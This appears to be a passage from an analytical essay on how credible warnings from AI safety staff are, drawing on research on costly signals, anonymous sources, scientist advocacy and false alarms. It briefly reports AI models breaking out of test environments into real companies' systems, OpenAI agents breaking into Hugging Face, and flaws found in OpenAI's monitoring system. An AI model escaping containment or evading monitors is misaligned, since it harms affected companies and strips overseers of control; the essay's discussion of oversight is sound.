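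People can also make the same mistake because they share a way of thinking. Many AI safety researchers belong to overlapping professional and social circles, which also have financial ties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both influential donors to the AI safety movement. If a researcher believed before joining a company that advanced AI could kill everyone, his fear is only partly evidence of what he found there. An engineer who arrived sceptical and changed her mind after seeing a test should persuade outsiders more.

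A 2022 poll by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, gives some independent support from before the disputes of 2026. The typical machine learning researcher polled gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10 per cent, close to the figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave four years later. The poll shows that the concern was not confined to a few companies, but the respondents were guessing about the future and had not tested the models now in dispute.

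### What a sacrifice proves

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, which by AIWI's account put about $2 million of his shares at risk. His departure is the best-known costly signal from an AI company, meaning an act that people believe because someone without a real concern would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. The degree can identify able workers if less able people find it much harder to get. Similarly, a sacrifice is evidence of serious concern if it deters people without that concern more than people who have it. If OpenAI had threatened to take back only $100, many employees might have refused to sign just because they were irritated, and outsiders would have learned very little from a refusal.

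Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make large sacrifices for false beliefs. A senator who already accepted his sincerity would learn almost nothing about the danger from how much money he stood to lose. To judge whether he was right, she would want to know what he had seen at OpenAI and how accurate his earlier predictions had been.

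The signal depends on what the person expected to lose at the time, even if critics can argue that the actual loss was smaller because OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Researchers who resign publicly may also gain attention, speaking invitations or a new career, and three of the six named insiders in AIWI's catalogue went on to found organisations. Sceptics should weigh those rewards against the expected loss, though few people could count on them in advance.

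*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Friedman that comes close to testing whether a sacrifice persuades people. Undergraduates read a media article in which an environmental scientist warned about the danger of winds weakening because of climate change. They thought the risk to humanity was greater if the scientist had engaged in civil disobedience than if the scientist had only urged people to act. The scientist's credibility did not differ significantly. The students were a convenience sample with few Republicans, so the result may not hold for the wider public, let alone for someone who gives up shares in an AI company.

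### Anonymous sources, documents and named colleagues

An anonymous source usually loses less by speaking out than someone who resigns publicly, and readers cannot check the source's record. In theory, readers should therefore find anonymous sources less convincing, but experiments have produced mixed results.

*Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain* (Smith, 2007) found that people rated a story about whistleblowing about equally credible whether its sources were named or unnamed. In an experiment with 620 people in the United States and China, Pjesivac and Rui (2014) found that participants in both countries rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible than stories that identified their sources.

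Smith's story was closer to a warning from safety staff, and readers may have thought that a whistleblower had a good reason to stay anonymous. A Pew Research Center survey suggests that many Americans make this kind of distinction: 82 per cent thought journalists could sometimes use anonymous sources, but 67 per cent would accept it only in special cases. Neither experiment tested a claim as unusual as a warning that developers cannot control their model. Readers might want more proof of such a claim, or they might assume that only an insider could know.

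Documents give readers something to judge besides the source. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project (2025) summarises an online experiment with 1,210 Americans, who found a news story more credible and informative when it cited public records that a reporter had obtained under freedom-of-information laws than when it cited academic experts, social media or no source. A leaked company document lacks the official status of a public record, and the company can say that it is out of date or only a draft, but it is still harder to dismiss than an opinion. AIWI describes a story from February 2026 in which more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI also disclosed internal documents. They alleged that management had ignored repeated warnings about sexual images of children, and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company can disprove a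 claim about the size of a team if it is wrong.

A former employee's warning can be more credible when people who still work at the company support it. When Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic in September 2026, they had current access to its research and could still lose their jobs. Marks also cited cases in which AI models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems, which readers could check without trusting him. However, all three men had worked at the same company and may have influenced one another.

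### What happens when experts take sides

Safety staff may worry that the public will stop seeing them as neutral experts if they ask for a particular decision. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues published the best known of them in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

In a 2014 experiment, more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The post had six versions, ranging from a report of recent evidence to a call for a specific policy. One of the researchers explains in The Conversation that Wilson could call for action on climate change, or even for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations, without noticeably losing credibility. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power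 plants, and Eos describes that loss as slight. People seemed to object more to that particular policy than to a scientist advocating a policy at all.

By analogy, a tester who asks for two more weeks of tests might lose less credibility than one who asks for a ban on new models. But the participants read only a short post promoting the interview, and the study did not cover opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible whether he campaigned or not. The climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to mistake the result for "a green light" to say or do anything in public without thinking about the consequences.

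Later research found that activism slightly harmed how people saw scientists. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, 491 people compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who spoke to the media and gave public lectures. They thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again thought the activist was less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's whole field less.

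Thürmer and colleagues planned the second study using the effect from the first, which was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. Seeing both profiles may also have made people more aware of the difference than they would be in ordinary life. The harm to the field is the more worrying result for safety staff, because a tester who goes public might make outsiders trust her colleagues, including those who disagreed with her decision, a little less.

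Dablander and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience. In some versions an invented environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it, and the rest had no scientist. Taking part did not lower the scientist's credibility, but neither endorsing the protest nor joining it did much to increase support for the protesters or opposition to oil and gas drilling.

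As Thürmer and colleagues point out, that experiment had no version with a scientist who stayed out of politics, so it could only compare joining a protest with endorsing one. Both results can therefore be right. Scientists may lose a little credibility by taking a side, but no more by joining a protest than by endorsing it.

The fictional scientists in these experiments did not criticise an employer, and no organisation publicly disputed what they said. A tester who accuses her own company may seem more credible than a climate scientist at a rally, because she has inside knowledge and something to lose. But the company can reply that she broke its rules or misunderstood the results, which may make her seem less credible.

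### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics think warnings from AI companies are mainly a way to sell AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise miracles both exaggerate the technology's power. When staff say they fear their company's product will end civilisation, they also make the product seem very impressive.

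Others suspect that the warnings are meant to produce regulation that suits large companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, accused big technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI.

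These critics have a point about executives. If a chief executive benefits from calling his product dangerous whether or not it is, the likelihood ratio of his warning is close to 1, and outsiders should mostly ignore it. But they should not treat it as evidence that the product is safe. In the earlier example, an uninformative warning leaves the senator's estimate at 10 per cent.

The charge that warnings are advertising fits safety staff less well, particularly when they criticise their own company. OpenAI's exit contracts discouraged former staff from criticising it, which suggests it did not see their criticism as useful publicity. Vague warnings that AI is too powerful may help a company's sales, but a report that the company cut its tests from months to days makes it look careless and gives customers no obvious reason to pay more. Most employees own shares or hope to, so a serving researcher's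 general warnings are still open to suspicion. Kokotajlo's warnings are less open to it because he put his shares at risk.

Whether a law protects big companies depends on what it requires. Rules that every start-up had to follow could help Anthropic or OpenAI, because they can afford more lawyers. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it is poorly suited to driving out small rivals. Safety staff have also disagreed with their employers about regulation. Outsiders can compare what an employee asks for with what the company's lobbyists want, and they have reason to be suspicious if the two match exactly, though a company and its critics may sometimes both be right.

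After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers", according to the Inquirer. His objection is a reason for staff to word public warnings carefully, but an attack cannot show whether a warning was true.

The public seems to discount warnings from people who run AI companies. In May 2026 Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* asked Americans about Elon Musk's claim that AI endangers civilisation. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* cites an Anthropic survey in which only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

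None of this research was specifically about rank-and-file safety staff. People who distrust an AI company might also distrust its researchers, or they might be more inclined to believe a researcher who speaks out against it. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a current tester and a tester who had resigned. That would be more useful to staff than another study of climate scientists.

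### How managers rate people who challenge them

Managers can check a warning against the evidence, and they know the person who gave it. If a tester resigns publicly over a failed safeguard, her executive probably learns nothing new about the safeguard. He learns that she was willing to embarrass him, and he may also learn that she cared more than he had realised. The strength of her concern could make him reconsider if he thinks she is the most careful person on the team.

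Even criticism that stays inside an organisation can damage the critic's standing. The management researcher Ethan Burris tested this in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), by comparing people who challenged existing practices with people who defended them. A summary by the Institute for Public Relations describes three studies:

- At 281 restaurants, employees who challenged existing practices tended to get worse performance ratings, and those who defended them got better ones.
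- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read comments from an employee. They rated a challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer than a supporter, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas.
- Fifty-one teams of four undergraduates ran an imaginary bookshop chain. Team members who challenged existing practice got lower ratings, and the leader endorsed their suggestions less often.

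Weaker employees may complain more, which could partly explain the restaurant results, but it cannot explain the experiment in which people read prepared comments. Burris told UT Austin (2009), while the research was still a working paper, that challengers also came across as less competent. Because he compared challengers with supporters, the studies do not show how either group would have fared if they had stayed silent.

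Finding faults is part of a safety tester's job but not of a restaurant worker's, so an AI executive may expect her criticism and resent it less. But nobody in Burris's studies went to a newspaper. *Keeping It between Us* (2021), by Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues, found that managers were less willing to support a suggestion an employee had made in front of others than one made in private, because the public version threatened their image. The audience in that research was co-workers, and a story in a national newspaper would presumably threaten an executive's image much more.

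A good relationship with a leader may not protect an employee who challenges them. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame expected leaders to be more receptive to challenging messages from employees they were close to, but found they were not. A tester who has spent years earning an executive's trust could still lose it over one unwelcome message, even a private one.

Colleagues can react differently from managers, because they may share the concern and have less to be embarrassed about. But they may also resent a leak that leads to searches of their messages or makes executives more guarded with everyone. Surveys of how AI engineers see colleagues who went public would help, but employers have little reason to publish any they have run.

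### Credibility outside and influence inside

A resignation persuades outsiders partly because the employee gives up her job, but that job also let her influence the company. Her knowledge becomes dated once she leaves, and after a year the company can truthfully say that she has never seen its current models.

Suppose a company makes eight releases a year, and a tester can change one in 20 by arguing internally. If she stays for two years, she can expect to change 0.8 of a release. If resigning has a 40 per cent chance of changing the release in dispute, she can expect to change 0.4 of a release by leaving. On these invented numbers, she should stay. She should leave if managers have stopped listening to her, if this release is far more dangerous than the others, or if her resignation could help produce a law that affects every company.

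Some people gain influence by leaving. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might develop and go wrong. He probably reached more lawmakers with it than he could have as an employee, but it could not give him a say in OpenAI's next launch.

The trade-off is less severe when people who leave and people who stay support each other. Coxon gave up his access to Anthropic, but Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's fears, kept his own. In late November Mills still referred to Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead, so Hubinger had apparently not lost his job for speaking out.

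If Anthropic's tolerance means that employees can criticise the company at no risk, outsiders should find a critic there less convincing. But they can learn more from the employees who say nothing, because fear is a less likely explanation for their silence. At a company that has recently dismissed outspoken researchers, a named critic is more convincing, but the silence of several thousand colleagues shouldn't reassure outsiders.

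### Warnings about harms that have not happened

Safety staff try to prevent accidents, which makes it difficult to prove them right. Their record looks worse when the company acts on their correct warnings, because the accidents they predicted never happen. Suppose a testing team warns about 20 releases, five of which would have caused serious harm, and the company fixes four of those five. The public then sees 20 warnings and one accident, and may conclude that the team was wrong 19 times, although it was wrong only 15 times.

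It can be hard to tell successful prevention from a false alarm, as with the "millennium bug". Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the problem. The repairs had removed real faults, but some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so at least some of the work may have been unnecessary.

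In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for deception and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still mention the episode when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release. A delay can be reasonable even if the feared misuse never appears. But a developer that has raised an alarm over a fairly weak model may have more trouble convincing people the next time.

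Research on weather forecasting suggests that false alarms can do serious harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, presumably because some residents had stopped taking shelter. In an experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly improve their decisions. They followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

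Safety staff could copy that last idea and give a probability with their warnings, as Hubinger did when he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But people can judge tornado forecasters over the years because they soon find out whether a tornado came. Hubinger's estimate could still be right if the decade passed safely, and nobody would be left to check it if AI did kill everyone. A smaller, dated prediction would do more for a researcher's reputation, such as a 30 per cent chance that a model will escape a particular test environment within six months.

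Staff can also lose credibility when other people exaggerate their findings. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* describes how a study of climate change and biodiversity drew valuable attention to a neglected threat, but media hyperbole raised fears of "crying wolf". It also argues that scientists may risk just as much credibility by keeping quiet about an extreme threat. A tester who waits for certainty, for example, may have to explain after an accident why she did not speak sooner.

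A real incident can be far more persuasive than an expert's prediction. The messaging firm Engagious tested arguments about AI on focus groups of conservatives and liberals, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July 2026 the firm cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August it replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

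Engagious did not give the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Its July groups also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is typical, safety staff may be able to win public support for better testing without first convincing people that AI could kill them.

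Testers are sometimes proved right by the kind of accident they were trying to prevent. OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, and the failed launch publicly vindicated them. If OpenAI had delayed the update and quietly fixed it, hardly anyone outside the company would have known that the testers were right.

Staff can get some of the same credit without an accident if they record a fault before the company repairs it and let someone outside the company reproduce it. METR and Redwood did something similar when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. Even if no agent ever exploits the flaws they found, their full report will show that the flaws were real to anyone OpenAI allows to read it.
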